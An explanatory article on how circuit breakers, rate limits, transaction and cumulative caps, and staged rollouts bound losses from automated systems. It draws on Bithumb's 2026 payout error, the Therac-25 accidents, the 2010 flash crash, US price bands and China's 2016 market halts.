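# Circuit breakers, rate limits, transaction caps and staged rollouts as limits on automated harm, and which AI harms they can cover

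## What it means to cap a harm

Automated systems place stock orders, send payments, install software updates and, more recently, carry out tasks that people request through a chatbot. They work much faster than anyone can watch them, so one mistake can repeat thousands of times before a person notices. Engineers and regulators therefore set limits in advance. A stock exchange pauses trading after a steep fall in prices, a bank refuses card payments above a certain sum, and a software company sends an update to one computer in a hundred before the rest. Such limits cap the harm a mistake can do, though they do little to prevent the mistake itself.

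The South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb had no working limit of this kind on February 6, 2026. It meant to give customers cash rewards of at least 2,000 won (about $1.40) in a promotion, but winners received at least 2,000 bitcoins each, according to media reports cited in The Standard's *Crypto firm accidentally sends 44 billion in bitcoins to users*. Bithumb credited 620,000 bitcoins, worth about $44 billion. It held only about 42,000, according to Financial News's *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026), so most of the coins existed only as entries in its own ledger. Customers began to sell, and the price of bitcoin on the exchange briefly fell 17%. Within 35 minutes Bithumb had restricted trading and withdrawals for 695 customers, and it recovered 99.7% of the coins. Customers had already sold another 1,788, which Bithumb replaced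 from its own assets. It eventually paid users about 2.5 billion won, according to Lee (2026), *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*.

The damage was small compared with the error, but nothing in the payout system had kept it small. Bithumb's chief executive told a parliamentary committee that an upgrade had left out the step in which several people approve a payment. He told a lawmaker that the exchange could in theory have credited 10 million bitcoins by mistake, nearly half of all the bitcoins that can ever exist.

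Even a crude limit would have blocked the payout. At that week's price, 2,000 bitcoins cost more than 190 billion won, far above a ceiling of, say, one million won per reward, which is itself five hundred times the basic prize. The ceiling would have had to be in won, because only the unit was wrong and a check on the number alone would have let the payout through. South Korea's Financial Services Commission later told exchanges, in *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026), to automatically block any payout whose unit or quantity differs from the plan. It also found that three of the five major exchanges compared their ledgers with their actual holdings only once every 24 hours. They will now have to do so every five minutes, with an automatic halt if the gap is large.

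### The kinds of limit

A harm is *capped* when a limit set in advance keeps the worst case per incident below a known amount. It is *open-ended* when it keeps growing until something outside the system stops it, such as an employee who happens to notice it.

Four kinds of limit are common in markets, payments and software. A *circuit breaker* automatically stops or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, as the switch in a fuse box cuts the current when a circuit draws too much. (AI researchers also use the name for a technique that trains models to break off harmful output, which is not meant here.) A *rate limit* restricts the number of actions per unit of time, such as ten payments a minute. A *transaction cap* limits the size of a single action, such as one payment. In a *staged rollout*, a company releases a change to a small share of users or machines first and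 widens the release only if no fault appears. A *cumulative cap*, which is closely related to the transaction cap and provides much of the protection, limits the total of many actions over a period or until a reset.

Each of these limits needs an *enforcement point*, a place in the system that an action must pass through and where the limit can block it, such as the bank's approval of a card payment or the server that distributes a software update.

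A *hard limit* blocks further action automatically, while an alert only notifies a person, who may be asleep. *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend*, a student's post on a Google developer forum, describes training a language model on the couple's old chats. The student set a budget alert at £5 and ran the job for about four hours at night. The alert did not stop the job, and the next day the student found a bill for £11,550. Google Cloud now lets customers who create a budget choose between "Alerts only" and an enforced cap that pauses the service once estimated spending passes the set amount, according to its instructions, *Manage spend cap budgets*.

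Two radiation therapy machines of the 1980s come close to an experiment on this difference, because they contained the same programming error. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, describe an accident at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, in March 1986. The operator of a Therac-25 corrected a typing slip so quickly that part of the software missed the change, and the machine fired with the wrong settings. It then paused and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The operator, used to harmless stoppages, pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations gave possible doses of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and the patient died five months after the accident. At the University of Chicago, the same error in an older model, the Therac-20, only blew fuses and tripped breakers, up to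 three times a week when new students were learning the controls, because separate protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. In the Therac-25, the manufacturer relied on software for much of this protection.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a fault makes a system repeat a harmful action. Write c for the cap on a single action, r for the number of actions per minute that the rate limit allows, and t for the minutes until someone stops the system. Write N for the number of systems that have the fault. N can be large because of what engineers know as a *shared fault*, one error present in many copies of a system, so that they fail together. The most that the fault can cost is then

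loss ≤ N × c × r × t

Suppose a program that pays invoices has a cap of $50 on each payment and a limit of ten payments a minute. If it goes wrong and the staff notice eight hours (480 minutes) later, the company can lose up to $50 × 10 × 480 = $240,000.

Both limits held all night. Yet nobody could have named that figure the evening before, because t depended on when the staff came in. The transaction cap and the rate limit together fix the speed of the loss, here $500 a minute, and leave the total open. By the definitions above this harm is still open-ended, only slower. (Slower is worth a lot. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes in 2012, or some $10 million a minute.)

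A cumulative cap B takes the clock out of the formula:

loss ≤ N × (B + actions already under way)

With a cap of $500 a day, the faulty program reaches the limit after one minute and can lose no more that day. The company loses about $500 whether the staff notice at midnight or at breakfast. But the cap resets each day, so the company loses about $3,500 if nobody notices for a week, and someone still has to check eventually.

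"Actions already under way" are included because no limit takes effect instantly. Google Cloud warns customers that enforcement lags behind usage, and that requests in progress when the cap takes effect will still finish and be billed. It suggests setting the cap a little below what the customer can afford. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) puts the delay for AI services at minutes, whereas ordinary billing data can take hours. Whether a delay matters depends on the speed of the harm. The Therac-25 had an automatic shutoff, but it needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, long enough to deliver a fatal dose.

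The other two kinds of limit fit the same formula. A circuit breaker shortens t by stopping the program automatically, without waiting for the sleeping employee. If it trips after five minutes, the program loses $2,500. A staged rollout keeps N small while people look for faults. The table covers the same invoice program, with the fault running for eight hours within one day.

| Systems with the fault | Cumulative cap | Largest possible loss |
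|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | $240,000 |
| 1 | $500 a day | about $500 |
| 10,000 | none | $2.4 billion |
| 10,000 | $500 a day each | about $5 million |
| 100 (a first stage of 1%) | $500 a day each | about $50,000 |

In the fourth row, every system stays within its limit, but the total is still $5 million because the caps apply to each system separately. Insurers have the same worry about AI. An executive at the insurance broker Aon, quoted in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, said the industry could bear a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims that all came from one AI provider's error. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal for insuring AI agents (AI systems that take actions through software tools as well as producing text), attributes this danger to widespread reliance on models from a small number of companies.

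One remedy is a single budget for the whole group. If the 10,000 programs share one budget of $50,000, N drops out of the formula. But every payment must then pass through one enforcement point, which is easy to arrange inside a company and hard between companies that don't know of each other. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) builds this rule into a design for AI agents, where the budgets an agent gives its helpers can never total more than its own.

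### What a cap does to rare, enormous losses

The formulas describe the worst case. A cap also changes the average loss, and for some kinds of loss it makes an infinite average finite.

Many losses have a heavy tail, meaning that most incidents are small but a few are so large that they dominate the total. The usual model is the Pareto distribution. In the version with minimum 1 and exponent 1, the chance that a loss exceeds x is 1/x, so one loss in ten exceeds 10 and one in a million exceeds a million. The mean loss is 1 plus the area under the curve 1/x from 1 onwards. That area is infinite, so the mean is too, and the running average of past losses never settles down. Eventually one incident exceeds all the previous losses combined, and reserves based on those losses are too small to cover it.

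If a hard limit stops every larger loss at B, the area also ends at B and the mean becomes 1 + ln B, where ln is the natural logarithm. The mean is about 7.9 for B = 1,000 and about 14.8 for B = 1,000,000, so making the cap a thousand times looser less than doubles the mean. With this tail, having some cap matters far more than having a tight one.

The level of the cap matters more when the tail is heavier, which in this model means a smaller exponent. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects estimates from real losses. For banks' operational losses (fraud, errors, failed systems), the exponents ranged from 0.7 to 1.2, with six of eight business lines below 1. For cyber losses, they were between 0.6 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.65, the same calculation gives a mean of about 30 with a cap of 1,000 and about 358, or about 12 times as much, with a cap of one million.

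*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes that one can never be certain that the true mean behind a real data set is infinite, even when an infinite-mean model fits best, and that practitioners often avoid the problem by cutting the distribution off at some level. That cutoff needs a real-world justification. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) mentions two candidates, the value of a building and the limit written into a policy. A fire cannot destroy more than the whole building, but a policy limit bounds only what the insurer pays, and whoever suffered the rest of the loss still bears it. Capping a harm therefore requires a limit like the building's value, which bounds the loss itself.

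### What the arithmetic assumes

All these results depend on three assumptions, and even the few incidents above put a strain on each of them.

For a cap to work well, the harm has to be proportional to what the cap counts. A cap on dollars works well when the harm is lost money, but badly when a $50 payment buys a stolen password. The measurement can also be wrong. While the patient in Tyler was receiving a massive overdose, the Therac-25's display showed that only 6 of the 202 requested units had been delivered. A cap that relied on that reading would not have tripped.

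A cap works only if every action passes through the point where it is enforced. Bithumb had an approval step for payments but left it out when it upgraded its system. A Google Cloud spend cap covers one service in one project, so it does not stop a runaway program that uses a different service. Customers can also lift the cap by hand, and it will not trigger again that month unless they raise the amount. If they move the project to another billing account, the cap is removed and someone has to create it again.

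The harm also has to stop when the action stops. Bithumb could take back most of its bitcoins because they were entries in its own books. It could not reverse the fall in price, which had already forced sales of other customers' holdings, although it could pay compensation for those sales. Compensation cannot make up for some other harms. *Irreversible harm* is harm that stopping the system afterwards does not undo. The Therac-25, for example, shut itself off in a fraction of a second, but the injuries kept getting worse for months. A limit helps against irreversible harm only if it blocks the action beforehand or if the amount it lets through is tolerable.

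## Trading halts for single stocks after the 2010 flash crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices fell 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. In this "flash crash", some shares and funds briefly traded at one cent. Several limits were already in force. A five-second pause in futures trading probably helped, but other limits failed to stop the damage and may have made it worse. US exchanges then adopted automatic halts for single stocks, which now occur about 43 times on an average trading day.

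The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, investigated the crash together. Their staffs' final report, summarized in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010), begins its account with one large order.

### A rate limit that loosened as prices fell

Investors were already nervous that day because of the European debt crisis. Standing orders to buy E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a further fall. Regulators did not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally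 disrupted the markets.

The company used an algorithm with its own rate limit. The company set it to sell 9% of the contracts the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how long the sale would take. Such a rule normally keeps a large seller from swamping the market. But trading volume measures how often contracts change hands, which can be very different from how many people want to keep them.

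The first buyers were largely high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell rapidly and seldom hold more than three or four thousand contracts. Once they had bought about 3,300, they began to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, mostly with one another, and reduced their holdings by only about 2,000. This trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster.

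Suppose that 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute. The algorithm, limited to 9% of that volume, can then sell 900 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 20,000, it can sell 1,800, although no new buyer has appeared. The algorithm's own sales could also raise its limit. If each of the first 900 contracts changed hands another 11 times within a minute, they would account for 10,800 trades, enough to allow 972 more sales. The 9% limit loosened as trading volume rose, which a fixed limit of 900 contracts a minute would not have done.

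The company had sold a similar amount before, when it placed some orders by hand and used algorithms that also considered price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

The E-Mini fell by more than 5% between 2:41 and 2:45:27 p.m., with a third of the drop in the last 15 seconds. By then the standing orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level.

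CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, objected to the emphasis on this one order. The 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and less than 9% of the volume while the algorithm was selling. But volume had proved a misleading guide for the algorithm, so it is more informative to count only investors who were building or reducing lasting positions. Between 2:32 and 2:45 they sold about 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000. The algorithm sold 35,000 in that time, more than the gap of 30,000. Other investors together sold even more, so the order was hardly the only cause. US authorities later also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader near London who had placed large orders he didn't intend to be filled, though economists dispute how much those orders mattered.

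CME also said that its limits on order size had worked as designed. The crash could still happen with those limits working, because a cap on the size of each order does little against a program that sells through many small orders.

### Five seconds

The exchange did have a limit that responded to the fall itself. Many investors place stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell if the price drops to a certain level. In a falling market, each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next order. According to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), CME's software paused trading whenever such a chain of sales would have moved the E-Mini outside a range of six index points in either direction.

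CME paused trading in the E-Mini at 2:45:28 for five seconds. Selling pressure eased somewhat, and more buyers came forward. Duffy (2010), CME's executive chairman, told the US Senate's banking committee that the E-Mini reopened at 1,056.75, just above its low for the day, and rose to 1,097 in the next three minutes.

The algorithm kept running and sold its remaining 40,000 or so contracts by about 2:51, at more than twice its earlier speed, while prices were rising. The damage had therefore depended less on how fast it sold than on how many buyers were ready, so a limit on speed alone, even a better one than 9% of volume, would have addressed only part of the problem.

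Nobody can tell from one event whether the pause caused the recovery. The price might have recovered anyway, because a 5% fall in four minutes attracts buyers once they are sure the figures are real. But the recovery began within seconds of the pause, after several minutes of accelerating decline, and the regulators' staffs credited the pause with giving traders time to reassess.

### One-cent shares

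While the futures recovered, many individual shares kept falling. Limits were at work here too, but each covered only one firm or one exchange.

Trading firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to pause when prices moved beyond certain thresholds. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were data errors, whether their firm could bear the risk, and whether the exchanges would cancel some of the day's trades. Many firms decided to offer less, and a significant number withdrew completely. This was prudent for each firm because it limited its own losses. But so many systems stopped at about the same time that the buyers everyone else relied on disappeared, which exposed the firms' usual customers to larger losses.

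For some shares, the only quotes left were *stub quotes*, which nobody expected to be used. Exchanges required certain firms to quote buying and selling prices at all times, and a firm that did not want to trade could comply by offering to buy at one cent or sell at $100,000. A market order to sell accepts the best price available, and many stop-loss orders become market orders once triggered, so shares sold for one cent when that was the best price left.

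The New York Stock Exchange already had a circuit breaker for single stocks. When a share's price moved too quickly, the exchange switched from instant trading to a slower mode, with a pause for new orders to arrive. But the same shares also traded on other exchanges, which carried on at full speed. Brokers' systems could avoid the pause by sending orders to those exchanges, which might have had few buyers left.

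It is less clear how much harm this re-routing did. The preliminary report by the CFTC and SEC staffs treated the harm as a hypothesis and also gave the opposite view, that the slow mode had attracted buyers and absorbed some of the selling. Based on the report's figures, the re-routing was probably not the main cause of the most extreme prices. About 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like shares. Nearly all of these funds had their main listing on a sister exchange, NYSE Arca, whereas the slow mode applied to shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange itself. Some people suspected that the funds had been cut off from buyers for a different reason. Shortly before 2:40, two other exchanges had stopped sending orders to Arca, under a rule that lets an exchange bypass a competitor that repeatedly takes more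 than a second to respond.

Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 98% of the shares traded were sold at prices within 10% of their 2:40 level. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, were at prices at least 60% away from that level. That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, agreed to cancel those trades.

As with Bithumb's recovery of its bitcoins, the exchanges could cancel trades because these were still entries in their books. But cancelling trades afterwards was a poor substitute for a limit. If a share stood at $40 at 2:40, the exchanges cancelled a sale at $15.90 but let one at $16.10 stand, leaving the seller with a loss of $23.90. Nobody knew during the crash what the cutoff would be. That uncertainty was one reason firms stopped trading, because a firm that bought a falling share and sold a related one could find the next day that only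 one of the two trades still stood.

### From pauses to price bands

The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. They did not trip in the flash crash of May 6, 2010, because they required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, which was down a little over 9% at its worst. The new measure after 2010 was a halt for single stocks that applied on every exchange.

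The SEC approved the first version of these halts on June 10, 2010, five weeks after the crash. If a stock's price moved 10% within five minutes, all US markets paused trading in it for five minutes. The rule at first covered only S&P 500 stocks, and from September also the Russell 1000 and some funds. Because every exchange paused, orders could no longer be sent elsewhere to avoid the halt, as they could with New York's slow mode. But the pause began only after the price had moved, so a share could still trade at one cent before trading stopped.

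In April 2011 the exchanges proposed a replacement, now called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which the SEC approved as a pilot in 2012 and made permanent in 2019. It forbids trades outside a moving range of prices, or *band*. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how it works.

The *reference price* is the average price of a stock's trades over the previous five minutes. After 30 seconds, the system replaces it with a new average only if the two differ by at least 1%, so that the bands don't shift constantly. The width of the band depends on the stock's tier. Tier 1 contains the companies in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, and heavily traded funds that don't borrow to magnify their returns. Tier 2 contains almost everything else.

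| Previous day's closing price | Tier 1 band | Tier 2 band |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% either way | 10% either way |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% either way | 20% either way |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day, the bands double for Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks priced at $3 or less.

A Tier 1 stock with a reference price of $25 has bands at $23.75 and $26.25. If a large seller uses up all the offers to buy above $23.75, the rest of the order cannot trade any lower, so it waits at $23.75 as an offer to sell. This puts the stock in a *limit state*, which lasts up to 15 seconds. Normal trading resumes if somebody buys the waiting shares or the seller cancels. Otherwise, the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which all other exchanges must observe. Investors can still enter and cancel orders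 during the pause.

The rule combines two kinds of limit. The band works like a transaction cap, except that it limits the price of each trade instead of its size, and the pause is a circuit breaker. The band provides most of the protection for an investor who sells 100 of these shares at the market price. It ensures that the sale brings in at least $2,375, when the same sale could have brought in one dollar during the flash crash.

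The band limits the harm from a single absurd trade but not from a longer fall, because it moves down with the stock's average price. If the five-minute average slips to $24.60, the lower band moves to $23.37. A stock can therefore lose half its value in an afternoon, as long as it does so in steps. This is deliberate, because a company may really have lost half its value, and a fixed floor would then keep shareholders from selling without preventing the loss.

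Seventeen exchanges took part in 2025, along with FINRA, which covers trading outside exchanges. Stocks entered a limit state 97,195 times that year, 29% more than in 2024, and 10,763 of these led to a pause. The rest, about eight in nine, ended within the 15 seconds allowed, without a pause. About 65% of the pauses were in Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more. The committee saw no need to adjust the daytime bands, and the exchanges made no substantive change to the rule in 2025.

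### August 24, 2015

The new rule's first severe test came on the morning of August 24, 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after steep falls in China. The rule paused trading more than a thousand times that day, often in exchange-traded funds.

Many of these pauses came while prices were rising, because of how the reference price is set. Suppose the $25 stock pauses on the way down, then reopens at $20 because few people are willing to buy. The reference price is now $20, and the upper band is $21. If buyers realize that the stock is still worth about $25, their orders soon reach $21 and cause another pause. The band depends only on where the stock traded in the last few minutes, not on what it is worth, so a return to a sensible price can trigger a pause just as a move away from one can.

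Funds are especially vulnerable to separate trading pauses. Dealers usually keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do that safely while trading in either is paused. Pauses in the shares of a few large companies can therefore make a fund hard to price, and a pause in the fund then stops anyone from correcting its price. On May 6, 2010, the trouble came from exchanges that kept trading while one of them slowed down. In 2015, all the exchanges paused a security at the same time, but they paused each security separately, even though many securities' prices depended on each other.

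### Do pauses calm a market?

The SEC expected pauses to reduce excessive volatility, the tendency of prices to jump around. This is hard to test because a pause happens only when a price is already moving violently. Stocks with pauses would therefore look more volatile than stocks without them even if pauses had no effect. Two pairs of economists have tried to account for this, and they reached opposite conclusions.

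Hautsch and Horvath (2017), in *How Effective are Trading Pauses?*, which a finance journal published in 2019, compared US stocks before and after the rule existed. They began with the 1,513 pauses on the Nasdaq exchange between June 2010 and June 2014, under both versions of the rule, and kept the 195 with enough trading before and after for precise measurement. For comparison they took 1,755 sharp moves in the same stocks between January 2009 and May 2010. In each of these, the price had changed by more than 5% within five minutes, enough to trigger a pause if there had been such a rule. They then calculated

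effect of the pause = (change in volatility around a pause) − (change in volatility around a similar move without one)

where each change is measured from the level an hour earlier. This is a *difference-in-differences* design. It removes lasting differences between stocks and the turbulence that any sharp move brings.

After a pause, volatility was about twice as high as after a similar move without one, and stayed elevated for about 30 minutes. The gap between buying and selling prices, which is a cost to investors, also widened. Volatility was already higher in the half hour before a pause, perhaps because traders rushed to trade before it began, which economists call the magnet effect. But pauses also tended to break the trend in the price, and orders entered during a pause helped predict where the price would settle. More traders were willing to bet against a sharp move when they knew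 a pause would protect them.

*Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) studies the Tokyo Stock Exchange, where pauses are far more common. If the price at which buyers and sellers would trade is too far from the last one, the exchange delays trading and shows everyone the imbalance in orders. It widens the permitted range every three minutes, and trading starts as soon as the price falls within that range. On March 13, 2020, during the market panic over Covid-19, Toyota's shares would have opened at 5,850 yen without the delay, down from 6,309 at the previous close. Trading began nine minutes late, and by then new orders had raised the price to 5,926.

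The two economists separated the effect of the pause from that of the news behind it by using the fact that Tokyo's thresholds are set in yen rather than percentages. A threshold of 50 yen is 2.5% of a 2,000-yen share but only about 1.7% of a 2,900-yen share, so the same bad news is more likely to pause trading in the higher-priced share. This difference can serve as an *instrumental variable*, a quantity that changes the chance of a pause but has no other influence on the outcome, which makes it possible to estimate the effect of the pause itself.

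The data covered 77,528 pauses at the morning opening among the 500 largest companies on the exchange from 2014 to 2021. In a simple comparison, stocks with a pause were more volatile afterwards. When estimated with the instrument, however, a pause reduced volatility over the next half hour by about 31%, and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Records of individual orders suggest this happened because traders entered many orders against the direction of the move during a pause, at prices attractive enough to partly reverse it. On average, about 14% of the initial move had disappeared by the time trading began.

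The result depends on the assumption that a share's distance from its threshold affects volatility only through pauses. Share prices could affect volatility in other ways, for instance because the smallest permitted price step is a larger fraction of a low-priced share's price. The result still held when the economists controlled for this and when they looked only at the hundred or so largest and most liquid companies.

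### Why the two studies may differ

Kasahara and Yamada doubt the comparison with an earlier period because the mix of traders and their technology changed between 2009 and 2014. A difference that looks like the effect of pauses may partly reflect those changes. Hautsch and Horvath had checked that average volatility, volume and trading costs were similar in the two periods, which makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out.

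The two studies also measure different effects. The American study compares a market that has the rule with one that does not, so its estimate includes any change in behavior caused by knowing a pause is possible. The Japanese study measures the effect of one more pause in Tokyo, where the rule was in force throughout and everybody already expected pauses. Both findings could be right, because a rule might make traders more nervous in general even if each pause calms them.

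The pauses also differ. Most Tokyo pauses come at the opening, after moves of about 1.5 to 3%, and their median length is three minutes. An American pause interrupts trading in the middle of the day, after a much larger move, and lasts at least five minutes even if buyers return after one minute. Because of the instrument used, the Tokyo estimate also applies mainly to borderline cases, in which a slightly different threshold would have prevented the pause, and a share that has lost a tenth of its value is not among them.

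Kasahara and Yamada also offer a weaker explanation, that the American sample consists mostly of small, rarely traded stocks. Such stocks account for many US pauses, but Hautsch and Horvath excluded those with too little trading, and their final sample leaned slightly towards large companies. Moreover, pauses in Tokyo worked better for less frequently traded shares.

The Tokyo study found that pauses calmed trading less after bad news than after good, less when the whole market had moved sharply, and less for shares that had been volatile the day before. These results are a reason not to expect too much of pauses in a crash. A pause helps only if somebody uses the time to offer a better price, and fewer people are willing to do that in a general panic. The five-second pause of 2010 was followed by a recovery despite such conditions. That may have been luck, or index futures may attract buyers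 more easily than a single share does.

Neither study measures the harm that prompted the American rule, which was ordinary investors selling at absurd prices. Even if US pauses double volatility for half an hour, the price bands still prevent sales at one cent a share, and they would do so without the pauses.

### Bands without automatic pauses

Several US exchanges were due to begin trading through the night at 9 p.m. on December 6, 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Overnight trading had until then taken place on private venues, and it made up 0.8% of US share trading in the second quarter of 2026. With so few buyers and sellers, one large order can move a price a long way.

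The daytime bands do not apply at night, so the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) added separate bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., to start on the same date. The exchanges noted in their LULD Plan submission that they did not need these bands in place to open at night.

The overnight bands use two prices, the official close and the last sale before 7:45 p.m., to take account of evening news. The lower band is 20% below the lower price, and the upper band is 20% above the higher one. If a stock closes at $25 and its last sale before 7:45 p.m. is at $24, it can move between $19.20 and $30 that night. Trading does not pause automatically when a stock reaches a band. The stock's main exchange can halt trading, but the halt then lasts for the rest of the night session. The SEC's reasons were that private venues already used fixed 20% bands at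 night and that a halted stock could reopen later, when more people were trading.

Unlike the daytime bands, these stay fixed all night and reset every evening, so they limit a stock's total movement over the session as well as the price of each trade. The limit is loose for low-priced stocks, because each band must be at least $3 from its starting price if the stock closed at $1 or more. A $10 stock can fall 30%, and a $2 stock has no lower limit.

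The exchanges chose to end the overnight bands at 4 a.m. so that prices can move freely when companies publish their results, which many do early in the morning. The plan sets no bands from then until 9:30 a.m., when the daytime bands begin, or from 4 to 8 p.m.

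## Market-wide trading halts in China in January 2016 and the United States in March 2020

A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all shares when a stock index falls too far. China introduced one at the start of 2016 and suspended it within a week, after its regulator concluded that the rule had a magnet effect, meaning that investors sold faster because they expected a halt. The US version stopped trading four times in ten days in March 2020, and the exchanges that reviewed those halts found no sign of a magnet effect. Because the two rules differed in several ways, it is hard to say which difference mattered.

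### Four days in January

Chinese share prices had swung sharply in 2015, and the China Securities Regulatory Commission wanted to give investors a cooling-off period in the next panic. Its rule was tied to the CSI 300, an index of 300 major companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. If the index rose or fell 5% from the previous day's close, trading in shares and derivatives stopped for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the rest of the day.

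Monday, January 4 was the first trading day under the rule. Shares opened lower after data showed that manufacturing had shrunk for a fifth month, and investors expected a ban on share sales by major shareholders to end that week. The index was down 5% at 1:13 p.m., according to Astro Awani's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets*, and trading halted for 15 minutes. When it resumed, turnover surged, and the index fell to a 7% loss in seven minutes. Trading was heaviest in the last of those minutes. Agricultural Bank of China lost 3.4% that day, more than half of it between the two halts.

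On January 7, the first halt came 13 minutes after the opening, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China stocks plunge to a halt after just 14 minutes of trading* (2016). After the pause, prices fell the other two percentage points in little more than a minute. It was China's shortest trading day ever. Shanghai shares had lost 12% since New Year's Eve by then, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

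That evening the commission suspended the rule, starting January 8. In a statement quoted in SHINE's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*, it said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump but had a "magnet effect", prompting investors to sell as the index approached a threshold.

The timing on January 7 fits that account, since the index fell about five times as fast after the pause as before it. The faster fall could also have happened because people who had waited 15 minutes to sell all did so as soon as they could. Both effects probably contributed, and two days of prices aren't enough to separate them.

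### Why the prospect of a halt makes people sell

Suppose an investor has to sell shares today to repay a loan. The market is down 4.5% and trading will stop if the fall reaches 5%, so it is safer to sell now than in an hour. The sale pushes the price down a little, which brings the market closer to the halt and gives the next investor a reason to hurry. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, trace this idea to the late 1980s and find the evidence mixed, partly because market-wide halts are so rare that most researchers had to study single shares or futures.

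*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a breaker has this effect even though nobody has inside information and the market otherwise works perfectly. An earlier version with the same title (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) sets out the steps.

Two groups of investors trade one stock over a single day. They see the same news but disagree about the stock's prospects. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares than they could otherwise afford. The borrowing is safe as long as they can trade at any moment, because they can sell before their losses exceed their own money.

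If the price falls to the threshold, the market closes until the end of the day. An investor who still owes money then cannot sell, however bad the news becomes, and could lose everything. The optimists therefore have to repay their loans by the time the market closes. To do so they must sell shares, and only the pessimists can buy them.

The pessimists will hold those shares only at the price they themselves think right. Write P for the optimists' valuation, Q for the pessimists' lower one, and w for the optimists' share of total wealth. Then

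price without a breaker = 1 ÷ (w/P + (1 − w)/Q)

price at the moment of closure = Q

The first line is a kind of average weighted by investors' wealth. If the optimists value a share at $100, the pessimists value it at $98, and the optimists own 60% of the wealth, the price is about $99.20. At closure the price is $98, no matter how little of the wealth the pessimists own. The $1.20 difference does not reflect any news about the company.

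Investors anticipate this, so the price falls towards $98 as the threshold gets closer. Bad news then lowers the price both because the company is worth less and because a closure has become more likely. This raises volatility near the threshold, which makes the price more likely to reach it.

In the main example of the 2017 version, the breaker trips at a 5% fall and the optimists own 90% of the wealth. Without a breaker, volatility never rises much above 3% a day. With one, volatility at the threshold reaches 6% a quarter of the way through the day but 4.5% three quarters of the way through, when a closure would be shorter. The breaker makes a gap of more than 6.5% between the day's highest and lowest prices less likely, but a gap of 4.5 to 6.5% more likely.

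These results are sensitive to the assumption that the stock's value can fall without limit during a closure, which makes any debt dangerous. Chen and colleagues also tested a version in which the fall is limited and optimists can keep some of their loans. There, the breaker still raised volatility when optimists owned 30% or 60% of the wealth, but lowered it when they owned 90%. The model therefore shows only that a breaker can destabilize a market of fairly calm investors. Its market also closes for the rest of the day, as China's did after a 7% fall, and investors have much less to fear from a 15-minute pause.

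Whether a circuit breaker leaves investors better or worse off overall depends on why they trade, according to the 2024 version. Some trade to share risk, as when an investor who cannot afford further losses sells to one who can. A closure harms both by blocking the sale. Others trade on mistaken beliefs and lose money on average, so a closure protects them. A breaker reduces total welfare if risk sharing is the dominant motive and can increase it if trading on mistaken beliefs dominates.

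Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how the economists tested the model on transactions from 2013 to 2020 in E-Mini futures, the contracts at the center of the 2010 flash crash. They measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an increasing rate, sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises, and trading volume grew.

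All of this matches the model, but a market near the threshold has also just fallen by several percent, which would make prices volatile under any rule. Such large falls were also rare, with the S&P 500 falling by at least 6% on only five days from 2013 to early 2021, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). All five were between March 9 and 18, 2020, so the evidence from closest to the threshold comes from a single panic.

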